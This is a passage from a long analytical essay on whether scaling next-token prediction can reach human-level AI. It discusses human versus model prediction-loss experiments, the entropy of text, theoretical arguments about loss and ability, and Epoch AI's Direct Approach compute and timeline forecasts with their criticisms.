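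Some of the gap arose because players had to guess fragments of words without having studied how the tokenizer splits words. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably. They could not tell how much of the change was due to tokenization, because the filter also removed many rare names, which models are especially good at predicting.

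The other game estimated human perplexity. Each of the 54 players saw a prompt and two candidate tokens, one from the real text and one generated by GPT-2 small, and rated how likely each was to be the real one. Comparing a token with every alternative in this way would give its probability. For example, if a person considers "coffee" half as likely as "chocolate", "music" also half as likely, and everything else impossible, the ratios to "chocolate" add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, so the probability of "chocolate" is 1/2. A person can't rate 50,000 alternatives, so the estimate used a small sample, weighted to correct for how GPT-2 had chosen it. The estimate also assumed that all players had the same probabilities in mind.

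By this measure, people did worse than GPT-2 small (117 million parameters). But the result depends heavily on the interface, which offered eleven ratings from 1% to 99%. If a player was certain of the right token and clicked 99% against each of 50,000 alternatives, the formula would give that token a probability of only 0.2%. Using few alternatives per prompt hides most of this effect but makes the estimated loss too low, by up to 0.5 bits in tests on models with known losses. Some players also found the scoring confusing. The top-guess game is better evidence because it doesn't require players to state probabilities.

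More recently, Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) returned to letter prediction in *Entropy of Ukrainian*. They had 184 volunteers play Shannon's game on sentences from Ukrainian news articles, starting from the 70th character. They then tested nine language models on the same sentences, which were newer than the models' training data. The table shows the results, excluding 30 suspiciously good human sessions.

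| Predictor | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| People, all remaining sessions | 1.83 |
| People, best 50% of sessions | 1.38 |
| People, best 35% | 1.20 |
| Gemma-3, 1 billion parameters | 0.98 |
| People, best 20% | 0.90 |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion parameters | 0.72 |
| People, best 10% | 0.33 |

Lavreniuk and colleagues chose the 35% cutoff partly because many volunteers weren't trying very hard. The figures for the top 20% and top 10% are weak evidence that the best people beat the models, because each session covered only about 25 characters. Picking the best of several hundred such sessions selects for luck and easy sentences as well as skill, and the models' results were not selected this way. The comparison is also inexact because the models saw capital letters and punctuation that the volunteers did not.

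All these games involve an unusual task. Reading is more natural, and reading times indirectly show what people expect, because people read predictable words faster. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) reviews this research. In earlier studies, models that predicted text better also matched reading times better. Since about 2022 the relationship has reversed, because the best models can predict words that surprise human readers.

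Oh and Linzen attribute this mainly to memory. A reader who doesn't know where Elvis Presley was born can't predict "Tupelo". A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens. A transformer can also access every earlier word in its context, so it can easily predict a name that last appeared many pages ago. The evidence for this explanation is mostly correlational. Reading times don't give a human loss in bits, but they do suggest that the models' advantage is not just an artifact of awkward guessing games.

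### Three quantities that people confuse

"Human level" in text prediction can refer to any of three quantities:

- **Human prediction loss** is the average loss of a person who reads a text and assigns probabilities to what comes next.
- **The entropy of human text** is the loss of an ideal predictor given the same context.
- **The indistinguishability loss** is the loss a model would need before judges could no longer tell its writing from a person's.

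To estimate the entropy of text, Shannon used a person as a stand-in for the ideal predictor. His range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits bounds that entropy, but is easy to mistake for a measurement of human skill. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, the blog post in which Shlegeris and colleagues first described their games, converted the range to a perplexity of 7 to 60 per token and compared it with the players' results. The lower bound is a limit on how predictable the text could be, given how often the subject guessed correctly, and nobody scored 0.6. Even the upper bound isn't quite a person's loss, since Shannon chose the probabilities afterwards to fit the guess counts best.

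A widely quoted human perplexity of 12 came from a different mistake. As Shlegeris and colleagues explain, a 2017 study asked people to rate how human various sentences sounded. It then fitted a curve relating several weak models' ratings to their perplexities, and extended the curve to the rating of human writing. This gives a poor estimate of the indistinguishability loss, because the extrapolation is so long. A 2020 presentation treated that estimate as people's own perplexity and concluded that people predicted text better than GPT-3, whose perplexity was 20.5.

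The entropy must be well below human prediction loss, because models have achieved far lower losses than people. People also saw very little context in the experiments with letters, at most about 220 characters. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that the loss of small open-weight models falls within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters of context. On web pages, the models' loss kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters and showed no sign of leveling off, although it did seem to level off for poetry. Human guesses therefore give only a loose upper bound on the entropy, which isn't enough to tell which of the fitted estimates of the irreducible loss is right.

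The indistinguishability loss is also below human prediction loss. GPT-2 predicted tokens better than most people, but its writing was less coherent than theirs. A writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to give the right probability to every continuation that some writer might choose. Suppose writers in a certain style use "large" 90% of the time and "big" 10%. A person can write either word without anyone noticing, but if they predict that the two are equally likely, they lose an extra 0.37 nats on average each time the choice comes up. How far the indistinguishability loss is above the entropy depends on how much text the judges see and how carefully they read it, so forecasts that use this loss as a target also depend on those conditions.

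### Why beating people at prediction proves little

GPT-Neo-125M came out in 2021 and could do almost none of the work that people are paid for. Anyone who had extrapolated the loss curve to human prediction loss and expected human-level AI at that point would have been years too early. Training people to predict better wouldn't change this much. Shlegeris and colleagues think that with enough practice some people could beat GPT-2 small or even a model ten times its size, but that substantially larger models are very probably out of reach. GPT-3 was already that large in 2020. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model may beat people at prediction and still plan badly, and that its advantage may come from storing more general knowledge.

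People do all of the world's research despite having a very high prediction loss, so intelligence doesn't require a low one. It doesn't follow that the loss models still have left is mostly word choice and trivia, because a model's errors may differ from a person's. For example, people have never had much reason to learn the exact frequencies of "large" and "big". Suppose a model's loss is 0.5 nats lower than an expert's on 99 of every 100 tokens and 4 nats higher on the remaining one, which gives the answer to a hard problem. The model's average loss is still 0.455 nats lower. But nearly all of the expert's extra loss on the 99 tokens is harmless, while the model's errors on the hundredth would keep it from doing the expert's job.

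An average over all tokens can't show whether real models are in this position. A more informative test would compare models with specialists only on tokens that depend on the specialty, such as the result of a calculation or the diagnosis at the end of a case report.

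## Why might a model near the floor be able to do most cognitive work?

The argument for scaling is that a predictor at the floor, with nothing left to learn from human text, would need the abilities people used to write it. This doesn't depend on comparing models with people. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a well-known example in a March 2023 conversation, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He described the last page of a detective novel, where the detective has gathered everyone together and is about to name the murderer. Predicting that name well takes a grasp of the plot, the clues and the characters' motives. Sutskever argued that as a model gets better at predicting such words, it must understand more of the book.

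A model at the floor would match human writing almost by definition, because its probabilities equal the true ones. If it writes by drawing each token from those probabilities, its proofs and lab reports will have exactly the same distribution as people's. It will write a correct proof as often as people do in the same context, regardless of how it works internally.

A perfect predictor can still be uncertain about how an experiment came out. If the first half of a lab report leaves the result open, the best prediction is spread over several results, and that uncertainty is part of the entropy. The predictor only has to get the odds right, given everything a reader could in principle infer. Sutskever thinks readers can infer a lot. Models trained only on text represent red as closer to orange than to blue, because facts about vision gradually show up in what people write.

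### Grammar first, reasoning last

Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) describes the order in which a model would acquire these abilities. An untrained model needs 8 bits to predict each character. Learning how often each letter and the space occur reduces this to about 5 bits, learning which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to appear together reduces it to less than 3. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense.

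After that, each new ability is harder to learn and reduces the average by less. Branwen's example is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that chooses between "he" and "she" by coin flip loses one bit on that word. The sentence has 73 characters, so this adds only 0.014 bits per character to the loss, although any reader would notice a wrong pronoun. Branwen estimated that forgetting whether a character is alive or dead adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. He concluded that "the last bits are deepest", meaning that the final reductions in loss require most of what we call intelligence.

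He also explained why training might produce reasoning instead of memorization. A model can store thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take. But the internet contains far too many different sums to store, so with enough data the model can reduce the loss more by learning the procedure.

Branwen took 0.7 bits per character as the human level and suggested that a model that scored below this would truly understand everything. The number comes from Shannon's range, which isn't a human score. Greene's results suggest that the threshold was too easy to reach, since the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got below it on English news and can't do most cognitive work. Branwen's account of the order in which models learn doesn't depend on the 0.7 figure.

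### Predicting an author can be harder than being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it, so a model trained on human writing could become more capable than the writers. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes and write down the product, followed by the primes. To predict the primes from the product, a model has to factor it, which is much harder. Similarly, to predict a news story, a model would have to foresee events that the journalist only had to report.

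These examples show that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability, but not that training will produce that improvement. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, a defender of the argument conceded that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss a particular system will reach.

Entropy doesn't depend on how much computation a prediction needs. A product determines its prime factors, so the factors add almost nothing to the entropy, however hard they are to find. Suppose a corpus of a trillion tokens contains a thousand products of two 1,024-bit primes, each followed by its factors. A model that can't factor them incurs about 700 nats of extra loss on each, which adds less than a millionth of a nat per token to its average loss. A model would therefore have to be an excellent code-breaker to reach the floor exactly, but it might come within a millionth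 of a nat per token without being able to break codes at all.

### From lower loss to combined skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, tried to derive broad ability from the scaling law rather than argue from examples, as Branwen and Yudkowsky did. They start from the idea that a model's misunderstandings appear in its reducible loss, which they call excess entropy. Their example is a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers know that "they" means the councilmen. If a model is asked who feared violence and assigns each group a probability of 50%, its loss is 0.69 nats, all of it reducible because a person would be certain.

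The theory makes four main assumptions:

- Understanding a passage takes a fixed number of skills, drawn at random from a very large pool.
- Multiple-choice questions added to the passage can test whether a model has understood it.
- A model's average loss on these questions closely tracks its reducible loss on ordinary text, to within about 10%.
- Reducible loss falls with scale as the scaling law predicts, roughly halving when the model and its data both become ten times larger (100 times the compute).

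Suppose a model's average loss on the questions is 0.05 nats per passage, and that it misunderstands a passage if its loss there is at least 0.5 nats. It can misunderstand at most 10% of passages, or the average would exceed 0.05. Since skills are scattered over passages at random, these failures can't all be concentrated in the same few skills without involving many passages. If each passage requires eight skills, Arora and Goyal's formula guarantees that at least 80% of skills have a failure rate of about 31% or less.

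If the model is scaled up until its reducible loss halves, it misunderstands at most 5% of passages. If we then join the passages into random pairs and count a pair as a failure when the model misunderstands either passage, at most 10% of pairs are failures. Each pair takes 16 skills, which we can treat as eight random combinations of two. Because there are again at most 10% failures and eight items each, the earlier guarantee now applies to combinations of two skills, and the failure rate is about 31% or less for at least 80% of them. Halving the reducible loss again extends the guarantee to combinations of four skills.

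Memorization can't explain a model's ability to combine skills across so many cases. Ten thousand skills can be combined four at a time in more than 400 trillion ways, while Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens. A model that handles even a tenth of these combinations must be combining skills in ways it never saw in training.

The theory's weak point is that it assumes the link between loss and understanding instead of deriving it. The guarantee also excludes up to 20% of skills, and the theory doesn't determine which ones. Arora and Goyal acknowledge that they can't predict how fast the loss falls on each kind of text, such as news, fiction or science. If the reasoning that research requires appears mostly in a small share of the text, the average loss could fall a great deal while the loss on that share barely changes.

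### An ability can hide in a tiny remainder

An ability that lowers the loss by 5 nats on one token in 100,000 lowers the average loss by only 0.00005 nats per token. At Chinchilla's scale, 0.13% more compute would have had the same effect. In Sutskever's detective novel example, a model that considers ten suspects equally likely has a loss of 2.3 nats on the murderer's name, which is revealed once in a book of perhaps 130,000 tokens. Identifying the murderer would lower the average loss by even less, under 0.00002 nats per token.

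In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2021) accepted that loss would keep falling and that a model at the floor would have a large fraction of human abilities, but suggested that most of the abilities that matter might lie in "the very last tiny sliver of loss", too small to distinguish from noise. If two models' losses on a typical token differ by half a nat, in either direction, a test would need about 400 million tokens to distinguish a difference of 0.00005 nats in their average losses from chance.

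One reply is that important abilities usually help to predict more than one kind of token. The reasoning that identifies a murderer also helps to predict legal arguments, bug reports and ordinary conversation, so its total effect on the loss is larger than any single example suggests. Developers can also choose text in which a rare ability matters more often. If the ability lowers the loss by 5 nats on one token in 1,000 of mathematics papers, it lowers the average loss there by 0.005 nats per token, a hundred times as much. Choosing text this way is scaling in the middle sense, because it changes the recipe.

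A second reply comes from janus, another pseudonymous writer, who treated the small size of the last reductions in loss as an advantage. In a comment on nostalgebraist's essay, janus considered a task that takes 100 tokens, where a single bad token ruins the result. The table adds the loss on each token if only one choice is acceptable.

| Chance of a good token | Loss per token (nats) | Chance of completing the task |
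|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.105 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 90% |

The last step lowers the loss by only 0.009 nats but turns a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. nostalgebraist answered that writing a convincing passage also takes many steps, yet the quality of models' writing improves smoothly. This is partly because a slightly odd word usually doesn't ruin a passage, while a wrong step usually ruins a proof.

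The objection remains strong for abilities that are both rare and specialized. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed that models learn skills as separate chunks, starting with those the training text calls for most often. If those frequencies follow a power law, the average loss falls smoothly even though the model learns each skill suddenly. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) likewise attributes scaling laws to the ever rarer features of natural data. On this account, a model would learn the reasoning behind original research late, however important it is, because it is rare in web text.

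### Text records results more than the work behind them

A published proof leaves out the failed attempts, and a lab report leaves out most of the decisions behind the experiment. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) described web text as the compressed outcome of a longer thought process and tested whether restoring the missing part would help a model learn. They further trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on a limited set of mathematical web pages. For one version, the larger model GPT-4o-mini wrote out the background knowledge and reasoning that might have led to each passage. The model trained with these additions solved 25.4% of the problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, compared with 5.7% after training on the original pages alone and 19.4% after training on step-by-step paraphrases.

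Some of the gain may come from knowledge passed on from GPT-4o-mini. To address this, Ruan and colleagues also gave a small model a little initial supervision, then had it write the missing thoughts itself and train on them. The model improved over at least three rounds.

Ruan and colleagues' model more than quadrupled its score on MATH, but *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) points out that they saw no improvement in loss on mathematical web text. The 2026 paper did find a lower loss after inserting generated reasoning at several points in each document, so the effect on loss may depend on the method. Still, the earlier result is a reason not to treat loss on finished text as a measure of the ability to do the work.

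The reply is that text is harder to predict when the work behind it is missing. If a text gives only the start of an argument and its conclusion, a predictor has to supply the reasoning in between, so a model at the floor must be able to do that reasoning. This is a good defense of the claim about the floor, but a transformer may not be able to reach the floor. Its number of layers limits how many steps it can take in sequence before each token, while an author may have worked for weeks between two sentences. Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit, but more training text doesn't. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2023) that models were bad at reasoning in several steps mainly when they weren't allowed to think out loud. An argument that relies on written steps uses the wide sense of scaling.

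### A perfect predictor reproduces mistakes

People write many false things, and a perfect predictor gives each one its actual probability of being written. In *The Limit of Prediction Is Not Omniscience*, Beren Millidge (2025) imagined giving a base model the words "The solution to alignment is:" (alignment is the unsolved problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). Even a model capable of producing the solution should not write it, because text on the internet almost never continues those words with a solution. Presenting the prompt as a textbook from 2050 doesn't help much, since text that opens this way today mostly comes from discussions of how to prompt models. Millidge argued that better prediction at first makes a model's output more truthful, but that later gains come from modeling the details of human error.

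According to nostalgebraist, much of a model's task is to work out "which capabilities you're not supposed to reveal right now". When GPT-3 received worked examples in its prompt, it did about as well on most of the tasks tested as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had received extra training on each task. Either prompting left much of GPT-3's ability unused, or the extra size had added very little. nostalgebraist later noted that a better way of drawing out abilities had made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size, which suggests that prompting leaves some ability unused.

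Yudkowsky compared the predictor to an actress who plays someone making mistakes without being prone to them herself. Suppose a pupil always forgets to carry and writes 25 + 17 = 32. The model needs the faulty method to predict this pupil and the correct one to predict the rest of the class. Later training can teach it to use the correct method every time. Sutskever made a more ambitious suggestion to Patel, which was to ask the model what a person with far greater insight than anyone alive would do and let it extrapolate from what it knows about ordinary people.

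That suggestion is hard to rely on for unsolved problems. No text by such a person exists, and Millidge observed that many theories about what causes people's writing may fit the data equally well. Scientists run experiments because observation alone often can't decide between theories. Millidge thinks reinforcement learning can take a model further, but only where something can judge its answers.

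Human-level AI doesn't require the ambitious version, though. A system that wrote research papers with the same mix of insight and error as human researchers would be doing human-level work, as long as the text covered the whole job. The objection is much stronger against the claim that prediction alone leads to superhuman ability.

### Ability at the floor doesn't fix the distance

Branwen himself wrote that he had never found the argument convincing because it felt "too much like a magic trick". Other methods also solve AI in theory, but they would need a computer bigger than the universe. Text prediction might be impractical too if learning to reason required more text than exists, or models many orders of magnitude larger.

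GPT-3 persuaded him because it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. He calculated that its loss was about half of GPT-2's, but he was comparing 3.3 bits for GPT-2 with 1.73 nats for GPT-3. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the reduction was only about a quarter. The correction helps his case, because a smaller reduction brought the new abilities. But he said he didn't know what a further reduction of about 30% would bring.

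nostalgebraist doubted that GPT-3 was good evidence in the first place. Larger models seemed to make the same absurd mistakes as smaller ones, only less often, without any clear new ability to reason. Later notes in the essay soften this, since early results from a large collection of tests showed some abilities appearing suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

We can usefully bound a model's error at the token that matters only if the model is close to the floor at that token. If the reducible loss there is 0.02 nats, Pinsker's inequality, which Arora and Goyal also use, implies that the model's probability for any set of next tokens is off by at most 10 percentage points. An average of 0.02 nats across all tokens guarantees much less, because most of the loss may fall on the few tokens that decide whether a proof works.

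The best open models may already be near the floor. If Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' estimate of the floor is right, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base is only 0.023 bits per byte above it on web pages from 2026. Anything the model could still learn from predicting those pages better would lower its loss by at most that amount. Sutskever has also become less confident that size will close the gap. In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expects an age of research from 2026 onward.

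The claim about the floor is therefore true in a limited form. A predictor that matched the true distribution of a broad enough body of human text could do the work contained in that text, though it might need further training to do it on request. This doesn't show that getting within a reachable distance of the floor is enough. That depends on which abilities a model gains only by removing the last few hundredths of a nat of loss above the floor, and on how much training it takes to remove that loss.

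## How much training would it take for a model's research papers to pass as human?

A model exactly at the floor would write research papers as well as people do, but no finite amount of compute would get it there. To forecast when scaling would reach human-level AI, we need to know how close to the floor is close enough. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed a way to calculate this, which they called the Direct Approach. They worked at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

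In 2021, Barnett had tried the simpler method of extending the trend in perplexity until it crossed an estimate of the human level. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (2023) explains why he gave this up. The level he had aimed at was in theory the entropy of text, which a model reaches only with infinite compute. The Direct Approach instead uses the indistinguishability loss, the loss at which a judge can no longer tell the model's writing from a person's. It does not depend on how well people themselves predict tokens.

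The method assumes that a model is competent if a judge can't tell its papers from people's. If the model's papers had a flaw that people's papers lack, the judge could use it to pick them out. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a chess program whose moves a grandmaster can distinguish from another grandmaster's only after 250 moves. Most games end sooner, so the program must play about as well as a grandmaster. The reverse doesn't hold, because a program that plays far better than any person can be easy to recognize for that reason.

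### How a judge gathers evidence

The writers in the earlier example use "large" 90% of the time and "big" 10%. Suppose a model uses each half the time, and a judge who knows these figures starts with even odds on whether a person or the model wrote a text. Each "large" multiplies the odds in favor of a person by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each "big" divides them by 5. In logarithms, "large" adds 0.59 nats of evidence and "big" subtracts 1.61. If a person wrote the text, the judge gains on average 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.37 nats each time the writer chooses between the two words.

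This 0.37 nats is also the model's extra loss on that choice when it predicts the person's text. The same holds for every token, so a judge who reads human text gains, on average, the model's reducible loss in evidence per token. Odds of r to 1 take ln r nats, which gives

tokens needed ≈ s × ln r ÷ (L − E)

Here L − E is the reducible loss and s is the slowdown factor, which is 1 for an ideal judge who knows both sets of probabilities perfectly. Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.247 nats per token on the published constants. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes 4.6 nats, so an ideal judge needs about 19 tokens, or roughly one sentence.

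No real reader is this good, so Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human judge updates in the right direction but only 1/s as far on each token as an ideal judge would. This is equivalent to noticing only a fraction 1/s of the evidence. A judge with s = 10 would need about 190 tokens to tell Chinchilla's writing from a human's.

The formula also relies on two approximations. It treats language as stationary and ergodic, meaning that its statistics don't drift and that one very long text is representative of all texts. It also assumes that a judge gains evidence from the model's text at the same rate as from human text. In the example above, a judge reading the model's text would gain 0.51 nats per choice instead of 0.37. Liu (2024) derives the same formula in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* and points out that the two rates become nearly equal only when the model is already close to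 human.

### From the length of a paper to 10³⁵ FLOP

An ideal judge needs ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats of evidence to reach odds of 100 to 1, so a judge ten times slower needs text containing 10 × 4.6 = 46 nats. For a 10,000-token paper to contain no more than that, the model's reducible loss can be at most 46 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0046 nats per token, less than a fiftieth of Chinchilla's.

With the best balance of parameters and data, the Chinchilla law predicts a reducible loss of about 1,071/C^0.1535, where C is training compute in FLOP. Reaching a reducible loss of 0.0046 would therefore take about 9 × 10³⁴ FLOP, or roughly 10³⁵. The largest training run at the time of the report had used about 10²⁵ FLOP, so the model would need about ten billion times as much compute.

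The 2024 refit of the law, which has a higher irreducible loss and a steeper curve, gives about 2,708/C^0.1783 instead. This lowers the required training compute to 2 × 10³² FLOP, nearly 400 times less. Changing the other inputs shifts the estimate even more, as the table shows.

| Paper and judge | Reducible loss needed (nats per token) | Compute, original law (FLOP) | Compute, refit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
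| 10,000 tokens, 10 times slower, odds of 100 to 1 | 0.0046 | 9 × 10³⁴ | 2 × 10³² |
| The same, but 5,600 tokens | 0.0082 | 2 × 10³³ | 9 × 10³⁰ |
| The same, but 53 times slower | 0.024 | 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| The same, but an ideal judge | 0.00046 | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 9 × 10³⁷ |
| The same, but 90% confidence | 0.0018 | 5 × 10³⁷ | 5 × 10³⁴ |

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* derives the length of 5,600 tokens from an average of 8.4 pages per published paper. The 90% confidence level comes from the main chart in Barnett and Besiroglu's report. A judge who stops at 90% confidence needs odds of only 9 to 1, or 2.2 nats of evidence. One verdict in ten is wrong, so the average evidence at the end is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.8 nats. Because this judge decides on less evidence, the model must imitate human writing more closely to avoid detection, which is why the lower standard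 of proof makes the training requirement 500 times larger.

A slower judge makes the task easier for the model, so the slowdown factor is one of the most important numbers in the forecast. Because nobody had measured it, Barnett and Besiroglu asked Epoch's staff for guesses and averaged them. The averaged estimate had a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th percentile of 289. For the length of text over which the model has to pass as human, the same percentiles were 3,129 and 141,714 tokens.

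The midpoints of these distributions are a slowdown of about 53 and a length of about 21,000 tokens. At 90% confidence, they give a reducible loss of 0.0044 and about 10³⁵ FLOP. This matches the worked example only by coincidence, because the effects of the longer text and the slower judge cancel out. If the two guesses are independent, the middle 80% of the resulting distribution runs from about 10²⁶ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP, even assuming the scaling law is known exactly. Barnett and Besiroglu had criticized Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which reasoned from biological milestones such as the human brain, for spanning over 20 orders of magnitude, but the middle 80% of their own distribution still spans about 18.

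Barnett expected the requirement to be between 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and took 10⁴⁰ FLOP as a hard upper limit. He based this estimate on his judgment of how long a text Chinchilla could write coherently. If it could write a coherent tweet but not a coherent short blog post, the slowdown factor s would be between about 10 and 50, and the curve for that factor would then give the compute needed for a text as long as a scientific manuscript. This is a rough way to estimate s, because it assumes that a judge would detect the model at the same length at which its text stops making sense.

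### From compute to dates

The forecasts concern transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI's interactive model assumes that automating science would be enough. It combines projections of spending on training runs, the price of computing and the rate of algorithmic progress to estimate the year in which the effective computing available for training exceeds the requirement. Its published results give a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050. The median is 2029, the 10th percentile is 2025 and the 90th is 2084.

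A requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP would put the median later than 2029, but Epoch AI made two adjustments that affect the date. The first lowered the probability of requirements near or below 10²⁵ FLOP, because runs of that size had not produced transformative AI. The original notebook lacked this step, and a reader noticed that it gave transformative AI a higher probability of already existing (about 12%) than of arriving between then and 2027. The second adjustment accounted for the method giving only an upper limit on the requirement. Epoch AI multiplied the number of orders of magnitude between each requirement and 10²⁵ FLOP by five sevenths, which reduced 10³⁵ to about 10³².

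The factor of five sevenths is a judgment that nothing in the derivation supports. It is based on the view that the true requirement is probably within a few orders of magnitude of the limit. The forecast dates also depend on better algorithms substituting for some of the compute, so they apply to scaling in the middle sense. Scaling in the narrow sense keeps the 2022 recipe, so the requirement would have to be met entirely through spending and hardware.

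Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) tested how much the forecast dates depend on the model's assumptions. The version it ran gave a median of 2033. Narrowing the range for the slowdown factor from 6.6–433 to 5–100 moved the median to 2039, and a range of 2–5 moved it to 2076. Requiring the AI's text to pass as human at ten times the length moved it to 2057. Convergence Analysis also put the refitted scaling law into Epoch's separate notebook, where the median requirement fell from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP and the median date from 2054 to 2044. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* used forecasting tournament participants' predictions as inputs and found that growth in spending made the most difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The participants' own timelines were longer than those the model produced from their predictions.

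Plausible changes to the inputs move the median by decades, so it is weak evidence for any particular date. Barnett wrote that the approach would most likely turn out to be useless for forecasting, but he hoped it was still better than the alternatives.

### Two hundred years of global GDP

Liu tried to measure the slowdown factor with data from *Human or Not?*, an online game from 2023 in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. By Liu's count, each side wrote 30 to 50 tokens, and 60% to 70% of the guesses were right. An accuracy of 60% corresponds to odds of 6 to 4, or 0.41 nats, and 70% to 0.85 nats. The players therefore gained about 0.01 to 0.03 nats per token.

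Training GPT-4, one of the bots, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Chinchilla law predicts a reducible loss of 0.14 nats for that much compute. Dividing gives a slowdown between 5 and 14. The estimate is rough because the game mixed several models and because a chatbot's style in conversation may be only weakly related to its loss on web pages. But it is the only one of these figures based on an experiment, and it is well below the median guess of 53. Replacing 53 with 10 raises the compute requirement about 50,000-fold.

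With a slowdown of 10 and odds of 10 to 1, Liu calculated that GPT-4 could pass as human for about 170 tokens, or 150 words. A scientific paper of 4,000 words is 27 times longer. The length for which a model can pass doubles with roughly every hundredfold increase in compute, so training a model to write a paper that passes would take about two billion times GPT-4's compute. Liu assumed that GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, so this model would cost $2 × 10¹⁶, or 200 years of global GDP. With GDP growing by 2% a year and half of it spent on this, the world would finish in 2133.

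Liu concluded that the first human-level AI would not be a scaled-up GPT trained on lightly filtered text, and that developers would have to add something, such as better data or a better architecture. This conclusion is about scaling in the narrow sense, and the cost estimate behind it is much less certain than it looks. The refitted law reduces the estimate from 200 years to less than one. But Epoch AI put the cost of the largest training run of 2023 at $61 million, and using that figure instead of Liu's $10 million raises the original estimate to about 1,200 years. Liu also kept the price of computing fixed.

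### Is 10³⁵ really an upper limit?

The method gives an upper limit because a model may be able to do the job without imitating people closely. It might do research in ways that people don't, or write in a style that anyone would recognize as not human. In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, written for Epoch, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023) described the report's result as a forecast of an upper bound on the compute needed, conditional on scaling laws continuing and the simplifying assumptions not introducing too much error.

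This result depends heavily on the assumption that the judge is ten times slower than ideal. A reducible loss of 0.0046 nats per token adds up to 46 nats over the paper, which gives this judge odds of 100 to 1 but would give an ideal judge odds of 10²⁰ to 1. The model's papers would still differ enormously from people's, and they would pass only because the judge overlooks nine tenths of the evidence. The model is competent only if the overlooked evidence doesn't affect the quality of the research. That evidence could be a harmless habit, such as an unusual preference for "large" over "big", or a real flaw, such as a subtly invalid step in a proof.

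If the reducible loss over an entire paper adds up to 0.02 nats, the inequality from the last section guarantees that the share of papers with any given property, such as being correct, differs by at most 10 percentage points between the model and people. For a 10,000-token paper, that is 0.000002 nats per token, which would take about 10⁵⁷ FLOP to reach under the Chinchilla law. The figure of 10³⁵ FLOP is therefore an upper limit only if judges notice the errors that matter.

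Sempere doubted that a constant slowdown describes people well. Judges who knew that they updated too slowly could correct for it, and real judges also sometimes count evidence toward the wrong side. Sempere's other example was a model whose output is nearly perfect but contains an occasional obvious tell, like the misshapen hands in early AI-generated pictures. Suppose all of a model's remaining loss comes from putting 0.46% of its probability on tokens that no person would write. Its reducible loss is then −ln 0.9954, or 0.0046 nats, which meets the target exactly. Yet it would make about 46 glaring mistakes in a paper of 10,000 tokens, and a judge would need only the first to tell that a model wrote it.

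Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment in which volunteers would uncover a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% confident about who wrote it. Volunteers would be rewarded for speed and for being right about as often as they claimed. Repeating the test with several models would show whether the slowdown is constant. They also suggested applying their whole method to noughts and crosses, chess and Go, where researchers already know how much compute it took to reach human level.

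### Other objections, and Barnett's replies

The forecast uses only the part of the loss that shrinks with scale, which assumes that the fitted floor, E, consists entirely of the entropy of text. If 0.01 nats of E were instead a limit of the transformer recipe, a judge would gain at least 0.01 nats of evidence per token however large the model became, and the model could never reach the target of 0.0046. The standard error of the refitted floor alone is 0.03, three times the size of this hypothetical limit.

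Barnett replied that E equals the entropy if the class of models is rich enough, but he granted that real models probably wouldn't converge on the entropy, because of constraints such as limited context. Scaling in the narrow sense might therefore never produce a full-length paper that passes as human, however much compute is used, and in that case the method gives no upper limit on the compute needed.

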